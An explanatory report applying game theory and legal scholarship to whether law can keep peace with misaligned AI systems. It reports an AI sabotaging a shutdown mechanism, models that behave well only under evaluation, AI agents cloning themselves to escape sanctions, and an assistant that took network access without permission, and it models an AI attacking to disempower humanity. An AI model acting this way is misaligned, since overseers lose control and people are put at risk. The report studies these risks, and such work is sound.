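# Can legal institutions make peace the dominant strategy for agents with unknown values?

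## The question and the game theory it needs

Legal institutions let people with different aims live side by side without fighting over them. Courts enforce contracts between firms that would be glad to see each other fail, and police arrest burglars whatever the burglars value. This report asks whether rules, contracts and courts could make peaceful conduct the best choice even for an agent whose goals nobody else knows, or whose goals conflict with everyone else's. That agent might be a stranger, a rival state or a company, but lately the question has come up most directly for advanced AI systems, and much of the recent literature is about them.

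The obvious alternative to law is to make sure that the agent wants the right things. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably with AI. Checking an agent's values may be as hard as setting them. According to the blog post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, if an observer cannot predict what a cleverer agent would do in pursuit of a given goal, the agent's conduct is poor evidence that it has that goal. Compliance with rules is easier to check. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether the company's decisions about breaks were close to the best possible by some agreed set of values. The post adds that law would lose this advantage if one AI became so powerful so quickly that only its programmer ever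 had a say, and that the AI's values would then matter most.

### A game of attack and restraint

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the strategies open to them and the payoff each player gets from each combination of strategies. Salib and Goldstein use a game with two players, humans and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI with goals that people do not want it to pursue. Both players choose once, at the same time, between two strategies. One is to attack, which means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other player. The AI might use a cyberattack or a biological weapon, while human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it, since either would end its pursuit of its current goals. The other strategy, which Salib and Goldstein call "ignore", is to pursue one's own aims and leave the other player intact.

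The model leaves out limited strikes because a side that strikes at all has reason to strike completely. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid a shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger coalition. The payoffs are as follows, with the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans show restraint** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

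These numbers rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used, so it gets 5000 instead of 3000. Fighting destroys resources, so a one-sided attack leaves a total of 5000, compared with 6000 under peace. Offence has the advantage over defence, so a side under attack gets 1000 if it also attacks and nothing if it doesn't. Two attacks destroy more than one, leaving a total of only 2000.

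A dominant strategy is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. In the matrix, if the AI shows restraint, humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, so humans don't need to guess what the AI will do. The AI's payoffs are the same, so attacking is dominant for it too. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, although each would have gotten 3000 if both had held back. A game like this, in which both sides have a dominant strategy of attacking but would do better at peace, is a prisoner's dilemma.

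Mutual attack is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one side stopped attacking while the other continued, its payoff would drop from 1000 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3000 to 5000 by attacking while the other held back.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because theorists have applied it widely to conflict without law, and partly because it is the hardest case to repair. That difficulty makes it a useful test of a legal proposal, but the model is weaker as a forecast because its result follows from assumed payoffs.

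### Three claims about peace

Different payoffs can give a quite different game. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that humans and the AI already depend heavily on each other when the game begins. The AI needs people to maintain its hardware and extend its data centres, and the human economy runs on the AI's work. War now costs more and peace is worth more:

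| | AI attacks | AI shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 500, 500 | 2000, 0 |
| **Humans show restraint** | 0, 3000 | 4000, 4000 |

Here each side does best by matching the other. If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 4000 by not attacking and 2000 by attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 500 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI's incentives are similar. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria.

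Comparing the two matrices helps separate three claims that are easy to confuse. The most demanding is that peace is dominant, which means that restraint beats attack whether the opponent is peaceful or attacking. The assurance game fails this test when the opponent attacks, because restraint then yields 0 and attack yields 500. The test is hard for any legal system to pass, since an agent under attack would have to do better by, say, calling for the court's protection than by trying to destroy its attacker.

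The claim that peace is an equilibrium is weaker than the claim that it is dominant. It requires only that each player do better by keeping the peace than by attacking when the other is peaceful, as both do in the assurance game. The condition fails for the AI in the same essay's milder version of interdependence, where peace gives each side 3500 but a lone AI attacker gets 4000. Humans would prefer peace with a peaceful AI, since attacking it brings them only 3000. But attack is still dominant for the AI, and humans can foresee this, so they attack as well.

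Let R be a player's payoff from mutual restraint, T its payoff from attacking alone, P its payoff when both players attack, and S its payoff when only the other player attacks. Peace is an equilibrium if R ≥ T for every player. Restraint is strictly dominant for a player if R > T and S > P.

The remaining claim is that the parties will reach the peaceful equilibrium. Neither inequality settles this, because it depends on what each side expects the other to do. Two parties who both prefer peace, and who both know that they do, can still end up at war if each expects the other to attack. Suppose that humans in the assurance game think the AI will attack with probability q. Attacking then gives them 500q + 2000(1 − q) on average, and restraint gives them 4000(1 − q), so restraint is better only while q is below 0.8. The AI has more to gain from a lone attack, so its threshold is lower, and restraint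 is better for it only if it puts the chance of a human attack below two in three.

### Three things nobody may know about an agent

In game theory, a player's type is what it knows about itself that other players don't. The term covers at least three different unknowns, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

An agent's goals determine how it ranks the possible outcomes. The running matrix doesn't specify the AI's goal, which could be proving theorems or making paperclips. The model requires only that the AI could use the humans' share of the world's resources and that shutdown or retraining would get in its way. This is much less than knowing the AI's values, but it still restricts what they can be. An AI that did not mind being switched off, or one that wanted humans gone for its own satisfaction, would have different payoffs. *From Conflict to Coexistence* also lists the assumption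 that each player knows the other's payoffs, which is awkward for an agent chosen for being opaque.

An agent's strength also matters because it determines how likely an attack is to succeed and what the attacker would lose by trying, so two agents with identical goals can face different games. Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into low-power systems, which humans can reliably control whatever the systems want; high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity; and a wide range of moderate-power systems in between, where an attack might succeed but might also end in disaster for the attacker. Their matrix describes only the moderate-power range.

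The agent's beliefs about what others want, how strong they are and what they believe can also affect its choice. These beliefs make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is best whatever others do, but the best choice in the assurance game depends on them. In that game, an AI with no hostile aims would attack if it put the chance of a human attack at 70 per cent, and people would probably conclude afterwards that it had been hostile from the start.

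*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) encounters all three. Its game-theoretic section argues that AI systems' goals are opaque even to their developers, that the systems have no reason to believe humans are looking after their welfare, and that humans can no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses human capabilities. These problems concern wants, beliefs and strength, and they call for different responses. For instance, better tools for inspecting an AI's goals would not help the AI learn the intentions of the people inspecting it.

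A dominant peaceful strategy is appealing because restraint is the agent's best choice whatever the others do, so the choice doesn't depend on trust or on its beliefs about them. It still depends on the agent's goals and strength, which determine its payoffs. Making peace dominant for agents with unknown values therefore means satisfying both inequalities for every type of agent in some wide range, including ambitious and strong ones. Most of the difficulty lies in how wide that range can be.

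### What an institution can change

In a model of this kind, an institution can do four things. It can change the payoffs, through fines or damages. It can change what the parties know about each other, through inspections, audits or a trial that reveals hidden facts. It can change what they expect each other to do, through a rule that everyone has read and from which each party can infer how the rest will probably behave. And it can change the available moves, by taking a weapon away or by adding an option that was impossible before, such as a promise that a court will enforce.

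Which of these helps depends on the game. In the running matrix, both players already know each other's payoffs and still attack, so more information would not help. The payoffs or the available moves have to change. In the assurance game, changing the players' information or expectations might be enough, and heavy penalties might be unnecessary.

The running matrix describes a world with laws. Salib and Goldstein call it a "state of nature", the philosophers' term for life without government, but they mean only that the AI stands outside the law's protection. Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may delete it at will, and the courts and police will enforce that right. The owner also collects the benefit of replacing a misaligned system, while the risk that the system fights back falls largely on everyone else. The law therefore already shapes the moves and the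 payoffs. Salib and Goldstein propose to change them by giving AI systems private-law rights (to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm), in the hope that trade will come to be worth more than conquest.

Salib and Goldstein treat law as a strong default, so none of this requires laws to be unbreakable. The default holds because judges, police officers and millions of other people each expect the rest to go along with it, and because coordinating a change to the rules is slow and difficult.

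### From Hobbes's sovereign to law for AI

The argument that peace needs an enforcer is usually traced to Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues that people are so nearly equal in strength that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody is safe. When two people want the same thing, they become enemies. Even those who want little have reason to attack, because the surest protection against a neighbour they cannot trust is to overpower that neighbour first. Hobbes calls this "anticipation" and the distrust behind it "diffidence". He defines war to include the whole period during which people are known to be ready to fight, even if nobody is fighting.

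Promises do not help, because whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy". In the running matrix, that player ends up with 0. A common power over both parties makes the agreement workable if it has enough force to compel performance. It penalizes breaking the agreement and gives whoever performs first a reason to expect performance in return.

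Theorists disagree about which game Hobbes was describing. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) review the proposals in *Unravelling into war*. John Rawls and David Gauthier read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, but that reading leaves out Hobbes's modest people, who would be content to live within their bounds and attack only out of fear. Michael Moehler, in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009), treats that fear as central. Schaefer and Sohn reply that an assurance game has a peaceful equilibrium, so it cannot show that war is unavoidable, as Hobbes set out to do. Hun Chung, in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), argues that uncertainty is the main cause of conflict in Hobbes and egoism is secondary. Schaefer and Sohn build their own model on a similar idea. Their players care how their holdings compare with other people's, and nobody knows how much anyone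 else cares. Trust then breaks down until attacking is the best response for every type of player, even if nobody in the population enjoys conquest.

How much government peace requires depends on why people fight. If the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma, the sovereign has to be able to punish. If people fight mainly because they misjudge one another, a far smaller government might be enough. *Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit* argues this for John Locke's version of the state of nature, in which war comes from disagreements about probabilities and from doubt over who will help enforce natural law. It suggests an "ultra-ultra-minimal state" that only resolves those uncertainties.

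The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to machines in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He thinks that if you had to move to another country, you would look for one where people wanted your skills, sold things you liked at low prices and kept theft and violence in check. You would hardly bother with how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. He thinks we should judge robots in the same way. While they are roughly as capable as people, we should want them to be able, law-abiding trading partners. Once they are vastly more capable, humans will be more like retired people living abroad on their savings, who mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thinks this arrangement could last if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with us. If they get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, he writes, "you shouldn't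 much care what exactly they want".

One reader commented under Hanson's post that engineers who can build a robot to obey the law can presumably build in other values too. The objection is a fair one, because the post mostly treats law-abidingness as a trait to look for and says little about what would keep a robot without that trait obeying the law. A later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, partly answers the objection. Hanson attributes the decline of war and theft there to better ways of making commitments and monitoring important acts, and little of it to sympathy between the parties. In his account, strangers need only speak languages that others can translate and know what behaviour to expect in equilibrium.

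Legal scholars have only recently taken up the subject in earnest, and they have taken two approaches. One is to build AI systems to follow the law. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes a "law-first approach" to alignment, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes legal alignment as an emerging field that studies why AI agents should be law-abiding and how to make them so. This approach still tries to set the agent's goals, with the law as their content, so it faces the same difficulty of setting and checking them. Salib and Goldstein take the other approach. They assume that the attempt to set goals has at least partly failed and ask how incentives could influence the resulting agent's behavior. The two approaches are compatible, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes both. It treats law as a guide for training and also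 suggests that private-law rights could let humans and AI systems make credible commitments to each other.

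## Penalties: when punishment makes peace dominant

The most familiar way for a legal institution to change the payoffs is to punish attackers. Let F be an attacker's expected penalty, taking into account the chance of getting away with it. In the notation of the previous section, attacking a peaceful opponent now yields T − F instead of T, and attacking an opponent who also attacks yields P − F instead of P. Peace is strictly dominant if R > T − F and S > P − F, so F must exceed both T − R, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, and P − S, the gain from attacking an opponent who also attacks.

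In the running matrix these gains are 2000 and 1000, so the expected penalty has to be more than 2000. A somewhat smaller penalty would not be enough. With a penalty of 1500, a lone attacker still gets 3500, which is more than the 3000 from mutual restraint. But mutual attack now leaves each side with −500, which is worse than the 0 from being attacked and not fighting back. Each side therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what it expects the other to do. This is a game of chicken, in which mutual peace is not an equilibrium.

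Punishment is rarely certain. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which started the modern economics of deterrence, the economist Gary Becker assumes that people commit a crime if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time and resources. Let q be the chance that a court punishes the offence. If the offence brings the offender's income to Y and the fine is f, its expected utility is qU(Y − f) + (1 − q)U(Y), where U is the value the offender puts on each level of income. An offender who cares only about the average result considers only the expected penalty, qf. In the running matrix the fine must then exceed 2000/q, which is 4000 if courts punish half of all attacks and 20,000 if they punish one in ten.

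In Becker's model, a state could save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because catching people is expensive while a fine only transfers money. This works especially well on people who dislike risk, because a small chance of a ruinous fine deters them more than a large chance of a light one when the expected fine is the same.

### Fines that nobody can pay

A fine of 20,000 is of little use if the offender has only 5,000. Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the full penalty. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a precaution costing $200,000 would remove the risk. The precaution is worth taking for society, since it prevents an expected loss of $1 million. But the firm can't lose more than its $1 million,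 so the precaution saves it only $100,000 on average, and it does better to take the risk. Shavell showed that such parties take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they wouldn't have to pay.

Limited assets can also prevent a fine from making peace the dominant strategy. For example, suppose the fine in the running matrix can't exceed what the attacker holds when the fighting ends. This generously assumes that the court can seize the spoils as well as the attacker's earlier property. A lone attacker holds 5000. If the court takes all of it with probability q, attacking is worth 5000(1 − q) on average, which is less than the 3000 from peace only if q is above 0.4. If q is lower, raising the nominal fine doesn't deter the attacker, because the court can't collect any more.

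Against an attacking opponent, even certain punishment is not enough. Each side ends up with 1000 after a mutual attack, so the court can take no more than that, and attacking is worth 1000(1 − q). Restraint is still worth 0. Attacking is therefore better unless q is exactly 1, and then the two are equal. With q at 0.6 and full confiscation, the expected payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI shows restraint |
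|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 400, 400 | 2000, 0 |
| **Humans show restraint** | 0, 2000 | 3000, 3000 |

The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Peace is now an equilibrium, but a player still does better by attacking if it thinks the other player is more than about 71 per cent likely to attack.

To make peace dominant, legal institutions would also have to improve the position of a side that is attacked and doesn't fight back. If the court gives the lone attacker's 5000 to the victim, restraint against an attacker is worth 5000q, which is more than the 1000(1 − q) from fighting back whenever q is above 1/6. Deterring attacks on a peaceful opponent still requires q to be above 0.4, and above that, peace is strictly dominant. However, a victim that no longer exists cannot collect damages, though an AI might be an exception if someone had kept a copy that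 could carry on with its goals. People would need protection that stopped the attack before it succeeded.

Criminal law usually lets people fight back, within limits, when someone attacks them. This is sensible when the police may arrive too late, but it removes the penalty for fighting an attacker, and peace is dominant only if it is the best choice even when the other side attacks. A legal system with a right of self-defence can therefore make peace an equilibrium, but to make it dominant, calling the police must protect the victim better than fighting does.

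Salib and Goldstein examine a partial protection that penalizes humans for deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. The humans' hostile option is then to exploit the AI by making it work mostly for them. An exploited AI gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, while the humans get 3500 if it obeys. The only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AI and the AI to obey. Peace is still not dominant for the AI, since it would get 5000 by attacking humans who left it alone, so people would make themselves less safe by treating it better. The arrangement is also fragile, because it has to give the AI more than 1000 and leave the humans more than 3000. That becomes impossible if attacks are somewhat more destructive, so that a lone attacker gets 3999 instead of 5000.

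### When there is nothing left to take

George Stigler identified another limit on punishment in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). A state that uses its heaviest penalty on minor offences cannot punish major ones more severely. If it executes people for both assault and murder, someone who has already committed an assault has no legal reason to stop short of murder. Stigler called this missing incentive marginal deterrence.

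Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned AI under current law expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it even if it behaves well. Threatening it with damages or criminal penalties would not deter it, because it has nothing further to fear.

How strongly the threat of deletion deters an AI depends on what the AI expects to happen if it keeps the peace. If owners deleted only the systems that broke the rules, deletion would be a severe penalty, since a law-abiding AI would have its future to lose. Salib and Goldstein think owners can't credibly promise this today, because they would do better by replacing even a well-behaved AI with one whose goals are closer to their own.

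The private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give AI systems something to lose. A court could fine an AI that owned property, or bar it from certain kinds of business as a dishonest lawyer is barred from practice, and could match the penalty to the seriousness of the offence. Courts usually base damages on the harm done, but an AI that secretly improves its own abilities may not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much the breach helped the AI towards a position in which nobody could govern it. This fits the dominance condition, which depends on what the attacker gains, not on what the victim loses. Such penalties would look harsh relative to the offence, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that excessive ones could stop AI systems from doing useful business at all.

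### Agents whose values nobody knows

The calculations so far assume that the court knows what an attacker stands to gain. If it doesn't, the penalty has to be large enough for the type of agent hardest to deter. For each type, let g be the most it could gain by attacking and L the loss that punishment would cause it, both measured by the agent's own values. A penalty deters every type only if qL exceeds g for each one. It can fail because some types have too much to gain from attacking or lose too little from the punishment.

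Very ambitious agents are harder to deter because they have more to gain from attacking. When the court can take everything a lone attacker holds, deterring an attack on a peaceful opponent requires the chance of punishment, q, to be above 1 − R/T, which is 0.4 in the running matrix. For an agent that could use far more resources, so that a successful attack was worth 300,000, q would have to be above 0.99. As T grows, the required chance approaches certainty, and only certain punishment would deter an agent whose aims had no upper limit.

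The chance of punishment needed to deter an agent can also vary widely with its attitude to risk. If the agent values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, a 23 per cent chance of losing everything is enough to deter it in the running matrix. If it values them by their square, so that each extra unit matters more, the chance has to be above 64 per cent. An inspector who knew exactly what an AI wanted to produce might still not know which figure applied.

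Other agents may not mind the punishment. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that any agent with goals needs resources to achieve them. An AI needs computing power above all, since it cannot run without it. The threat of losing its computers should therefore influence an AI even if it feels no fear and places no value on its own survival. This argument is persuasive for an agent with long-term projects, but less so for one that would achieve its goal through the attack itself, because it would have no use for computers afterwards.

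An agent that wants to harm its victim is even harder to deter. Suppose an agent values each unit its victim loses as much as w units of its own gain. A peaceful victim loses 3000 in a successful attack, so the attacker gets an additional 3000w that no court can confiscate. If w is 1, this equals what the agent would get from peace, so it would be indifferent between peace and attack even if a court were certain to confiscate all its assets. If w is more than 1, no fine can deter it. Compensating the victim would help, because it would undo the harm the agent wanted, but again only if the victim survived.

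Ordinary law doesn't have to meet such a demanding standard. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe legal systems as deterring some of the worst actions and leaving society to encourage good conduct by other means, and they think the same principles can apply to AI. Becker assumed that preventing every crime would cost too much. A town can tolerate a few burglars whom no penalty deters, since each does limited damage and the police can lock them up afterwards. It is much harder to tolerate even one undeterred agent that could permanently disempower everyone else.

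### Finding the right agent

Penalties also require someone to work out who committed the offence. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how hard this could be with a story. A person asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection, and the assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from several companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and no one admits to running the one that approved the change.

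Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to a human owner or user, so that a court can punish that person. This is often useful, but the person may be abroad, dead or judgment-proof, or may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. *Superintelligence and Law* gives the example of a founder who lets AI agents do a start-up's market research, product design and financial forecasts unsupervised. The agents may do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if people did them, but holding the founder liable would be difficult.

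"Thick" identity sorts AI systems into separate agents with stable goals, so that a court can penalize the agent that chose to break the law. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always punish Anna for Betty's crimes and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins share the same aims and don't mind who achieves them, Anna can confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her money to Betty before the court seizes it. Deterring them would then require punishing both. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an AI agent under sanctions could similarly clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start a new one to escape its debts.

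Deletion may not even punish the agent. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. o3 resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself", and models that already resisted did so more when told that they had no other copies. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is fairly weak, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons. But if Arbel and colleagues are right, deleting one copy would be a much lighter penalty than it seems.

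Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It would hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each action would need a secure digital key, and the AI holding the main key could give others limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public registry would let customers check the key and investigators trace the company to its owners.

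A court could then fine the A-corp without knowing how many AI systems were inside it. Because a fine would take resources those systems need, the AI in charge would have reason to share control only with others whose goals it trusted. A-corps in which control was shared with the wrong systems would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the rest to act like single agents with consistent goals, and to avoid breaking the law even if none of the AI systems inside them cares about it.

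Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check the AI's credentials, and money launderers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They therefore want to require registration for AI agents that take significant actions, and to make businesses check it the way banks verify customers. An unregistered AI would then struggle to buy computing power.

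Such a system would probably make punishment for fraud or unpaid debts much more likely. It would be less useful against an AI planning an all-out attack, which would have no reason to sign its actions with a registered key and might expect to defeat the enforcer anyway.

### Assets that a court can seize

Once a court has found the right agent, it still has to collect the penalty. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that AI systems are not currently legal actors, so a court can't fine them directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an enslaved person could manage and that limited the owner's liability. The law could require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to pay for any damage they caused. Authorities could also cut off agents' network access or make them pay for their own computing, so that an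 agent without money would stop running.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that the law can already penalize things that are not legal persons. English courts can treat a ship as the defendant in a lawsuit. Spanish investment funds lack legal personhood but have their own tax numbers and assets, and courts can fine them directly. Britain's authorized unit trusts are similar, and a financial regulator can suspend them. An AI could similarly have a separate fund of money or computing time, and a regulator could revoke its right to operate after repeated violations.

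These arrangements would make small penalties practical, but Shavell's problem would remain because the court could collect only what is in the separate fund. In the running matrix, if the court can reach the fund but not the spoils of an attack, the fund has to contain more than 2000 even when punishment is certain. That is two-thirds of what the agent would get from peace. If the chance of punishment is one in two, the fund has to exceed 4000, which is more than the agent would have. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them, so victims could usually collect only from the A-corp itself. Courts could still pursue owners who had given an A-corp too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues would make owners fully liable if this proved necessary in practice.

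### Training AI systems to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents want to obey the law, as an alternative to punishing them from outside. Developers would build agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit their users. The researchers fear that customers will otherwise buy "AI henchmen" that do whatever they are told. AI agents would have legal duties but not the rights of legal persons. Those used in high-risk settings, especially by governments, would have to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment. O'Keefe and colleagues think liability after the event will often be inadequate because violations are hard to detect and some defendants have legal immunity.

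If this training worked, it would avoid most of the difficulties with penalties. An agent that strongly objected to breaking the law would be worse off by its own values every time it did so, whether or not anyone caught it. So q would effectively be 1 in the dominance condition, and nobody would have to find the agent's assets.

Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can produce such agents. O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that obedience to law is easier to instil than other values, and experiments have found that some models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. The likely result is "performative compliance", in which an AI obeys the law under evaluation and breaks it when supervision weakens. Hernandez Delgado suggests testing for models that obey only in some situations and continuing to monitor models after deployment.

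Hernandez Delgado also asks whether AI systems should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An AI that followed only the letter could look for loopholes. To follow the spirit, it would need to understand the purposes behind the rules, which brings back the problem of giving it the right values. This is a strong objection to relying on law for every decision an AI makes, but it matters less for keeping the peace, because a ban on killing people or seizing their property leaves less room for interpretation than most laws.

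*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which O'Keefe co-wrote, makes a more modest case. It treats obeying the law as a minimum standard that other approaches to alignment should supplement, and it lists both technical measures and legal sanctions as ways to enforce compliance. Using both makes sense because an AI that obeys only while someone is watching behaves much like an offender in Becker's model. Training has failed to change what it wants, but it still responds to the likelihood and severity of punishment. Penalties could restrain it if inspectors caught it often enough and it had enough to lose.

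## Contracts and repeated trade

Penalties make attack less attractive, while rights can make peace more attractive to an agent that would otherwise gain little from it. Salib and Goldstein compare private-law rights with negative rights, their name for the partial protection against deletion and retraining discussed in the previous section. Either set would improve the AI's position, but they think only private-law rights could keep the peace reliably, because these allow trade, which creates new wealth, while protection from harm only moves wealth from humans to the AI.

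### Protection from harm

Under negative rights, the only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. The full payoffs, with the human payoff first, are:

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit the AI** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **Humans leave it alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

In the equilibrium, the two sides share 5000, the same amount humans alone would get from a successful attack in the running matrix. The law only transfers 1500 of it to the AI.

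The transfer must be more than 1000 for the AI to obey, and less than 2000 for humans to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. In the notation of the earlier sections, a workable transfer exists only if T > R + P, so the payoff from a lone attack must be more than 4000.

This is why the arrangement fails when Salib and Goldstein lower that payoff to 3999. Oddly, it fails because war has become less profitable. To tell whether negative rights could work at all, a legislature would have to know quite accurately the payoffs of a war that nobody has fought.

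Negative rights also lack credibility. Everything they give the AI comes out of the humans' share, so humans always have a reason to take it back. If both sides expect the protected game to last some number of rounds and the lawless game to follow, the AI expects an attack at the end and has reason to strike first. Humans can work this out too. The danger is greater if the AI is growing stronger, because humans who expect to be weaker later have a reason to fight now.

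### A sale with and without a court

Ordinary commerce contains the same dilemma on a small scale. Suppose a seller has goods that a buyer values more than she does. If no court will enforce their agreement, Salib and Goldstein give the following payoffs, with the buyer's first:

| | Seller keeps the goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Buyer pays** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

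If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by keeping her money and 3 by paying. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer gets 1 by keeping her money and 0 by paying. The seller faces the same payoffs, so both break their word and end up with 1 each. If they foresee this, they won't bargain. Nobody gets hurt, but they miss out on the 4 units of value that an honest exchange would have created.

A court changes the payoffs by making whoever breaks the agreement compensate the other:

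| | Seller keeps the goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Keeping the agreement now yields 3 with an honest partner, while breaking it yields 2. With a dishonest partner, keeping it yields 2 and breaking it yields 1, so keeping it is the dominant strategy. In this small game, law does achieve the most demanding of the three claims about peace, because the victim of a broken contract survives to sue. A court can raise an unpaid seller's payoff from 0 to 2, but it cannot compensate a victim that an attack has destroyed.

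These payoffs assume that the court acts on every breach. Suppose instead that it acts on a fraction q of breaches, and the victim collects damages only when it does. A lone cheat then gets 2 with probability q and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 3q, while the victim averages 2q. Honesty is the better reply to an honest partner if 3 > 5 − 3q, so q must be above two thirds. It is the better reply to a cheat if 2q > 1, so q must be above one half. Honesty is dominant only if both conditions hold, so the court must act on more than two thirds of breaches.

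If the court acts in 60 per cent of cases, cheating an honest partner brings 3.2 on average and honesty brings 3. Each party would then cheat if it expected honesty and be honest if it expected cheating, as in the game of chicken in the previous section. Below 50 per cent, the parties are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Becker's state could make up for rare punishment with heavier fines, but courts in contract cases usually limit damages to the value of what the other party promised. Heavier damages would help with the second condition only if they went to the victim.

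Repeated trade can sometimes keep both parties honest without a court. Suppose the same two parties can trade indefinitely, and each will refuse to trade honestly again after being cheated once. Let the discount factor δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that each party puts on the next round relative to this one. Honest trade is then worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Honest trade is worth more if δ is above one half, so even fairly impatient partners could trade honestly without a court.

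Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) found that close-knit neighbours settle disputes mostly through informal norms and reputation. Salib and Goldstein reply that formal rules become vital once trade is complex, widespread and between strangers, as they expect trade with AI systems to be. An AI that could reappear under new credentials would also have little reputation to lose.

### Why not a contract against fighting?

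Salib and Goldstein explain why a contract between humans and the AI not to attack each other would fail, even if contracts can solve the buyer's and seller's dilemma. If the AI broke the contract by permanently disempowering humanity, no working court would remain to hear the case, and perhaps nobody to bring it, while if humans broke it by destroying the AI, the claimant would be gone. In the calculation above, a successful breach reduces q to zero. More generally, parties cannot credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institution that enforces their promises.

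An AI needs computing power for almost any goal, and people own the computers. It might agree to a small contract, such as designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. If either side cheated, the other could go to court, because breaking such a small contract would leave the legal system intact.

Current law makes this sort of bargain nearly impossible. The other party could take the vaccine and refuse to provide the computing time. The AI's owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned, forbid it to deal with anyone else, or threaten to delete it. The AI could offer the owner a share of the proceeds, but the owner could break that agreement too.

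Enforceable contracts would solve these problems, but they would not remove the incentive to attack. Each exchange gives a party a payoff of 3, while a successful attack gives it 5000. The argument for peace therefore depends on how many exchanges there will be.

### Where the 1,667 rounds come from

Salib and Goldstein combine the two games. In each round, a player can either attack or take part in an exchange, honestly or dishonestly. If neither attacks, both collect the small payoffs from the exchange and play another round. An attack ends the game, with the same payoffs as in the running matrix.

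Honest trade brings each side 3 per round. After 1,666 rounds each has 4998, and after 1,667 rounds each has 5001, which is more than anyone could get by attacking. If both sides expect to trade at least that many times, the long game reduces to this:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5000 | over 5000 each |

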